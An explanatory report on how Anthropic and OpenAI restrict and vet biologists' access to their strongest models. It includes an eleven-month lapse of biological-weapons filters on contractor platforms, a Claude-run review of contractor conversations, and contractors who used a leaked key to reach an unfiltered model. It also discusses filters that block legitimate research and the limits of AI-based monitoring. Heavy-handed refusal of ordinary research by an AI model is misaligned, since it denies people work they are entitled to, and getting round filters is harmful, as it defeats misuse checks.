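Anthropic admits that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", which is the best evidence that the filters block legitimate research. It also calls biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good. If that is right, each month of delay in making Fable usable for this work could harm patients.

It is unclear how much limiting access to the strongest models holds back drug development. Experiments and trials take up most of drug development, so using a somewhat weaker model for analysis may delay a drug very little. The limits would matter more if the strongest models chose better drug targets, but nobody has shown in trials that they do.

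The limits also affect some scientists more than others. A large drug company can assign staff to an application and wait for an answer. A small laboratory studying a rare disease may not have time for this, although Anthropic's grants are partly meant for such laboratories. Anthropic's own scientists have published results using Mythos models and models the company hasn't released to anyone. Anthropic hasn't reported which models its drug programmes use, but customers could reasonably ask whether those programmes have better tools than customers do.

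### Whether the vetting is too loose

A failure at Anthropic gives some support to fears about vetting. The company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and judge the answers. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons filters didn't work on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports.

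Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic later found that many of those vendors couldn't have stopped even attackers in its CB-1 category. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of flagged conversations, so nobody reviewed those conversations at the time.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

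- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams
- 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards
- 62 came from other contractors.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the test conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have had both good and bad uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the failure increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

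That is reassuring, but the search depended on Claude recognising harmful material. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so the search could have missed the people it was most important to find. The company also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they used Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

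Neither incident involved the Life Sciences Verification Program, so they are only indirect evidence about it. A few vetted organisations are much easier to check than 50,000 contractors. But if Anthropic approved a company and let it choose which employees could use Mythos, Anthropic would still be relying on the company to screen them.

Vetting can still reduce both risks and false alarms. In the earlier example, if checks on users made dangerous requests 100 times rarer, a filter could miss 100 times as large a share of them and still let through the same number. Anthropic could then allow much more ordinary research. This works only if the checks are as good as Anthropic thinks, which an outside audit could test. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one of the company's risk reports, but it hadn't done so by August.

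### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* also describes special access for biologists, to a less restricted version of its services in general rather than to GPT-Rosalind in particular. An institution must have a service agreement with OpenAI, which then considers how the institution plans to use the models, its biosafety and security controls, and other factors. Approved users can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects.

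Like Anthropic, OpenAI admits that its usual safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes. Both companies offer versions with looser safeguards only to customers they have checked. OpenAI discloses more about what it checks, so laboratories have a better idea of how to prepare. Anthropic developed its programme with the American government, which may improve the checks but could also slow access for laboratories abroad.

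### The position in December 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay the same day.

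Amodei says that the danger from AI depends on its developers' choices, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it. The contractors' case partly supports that complaint, because Anthropic had chosen to run filters and didn't notice for eleven months that they were off.

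The pause gives Anthropic a stronger commercial reason to improve its filters. It can't sell a new frontier model to programmers until it does, and more precise filters could also let Fable answer more biologists. Vetted laboratories may still get new Mythos models, since the pause covers only general release. If Anthropic counts new Opus models as frontier models, other biologists will have to keep using Opus 5.5.
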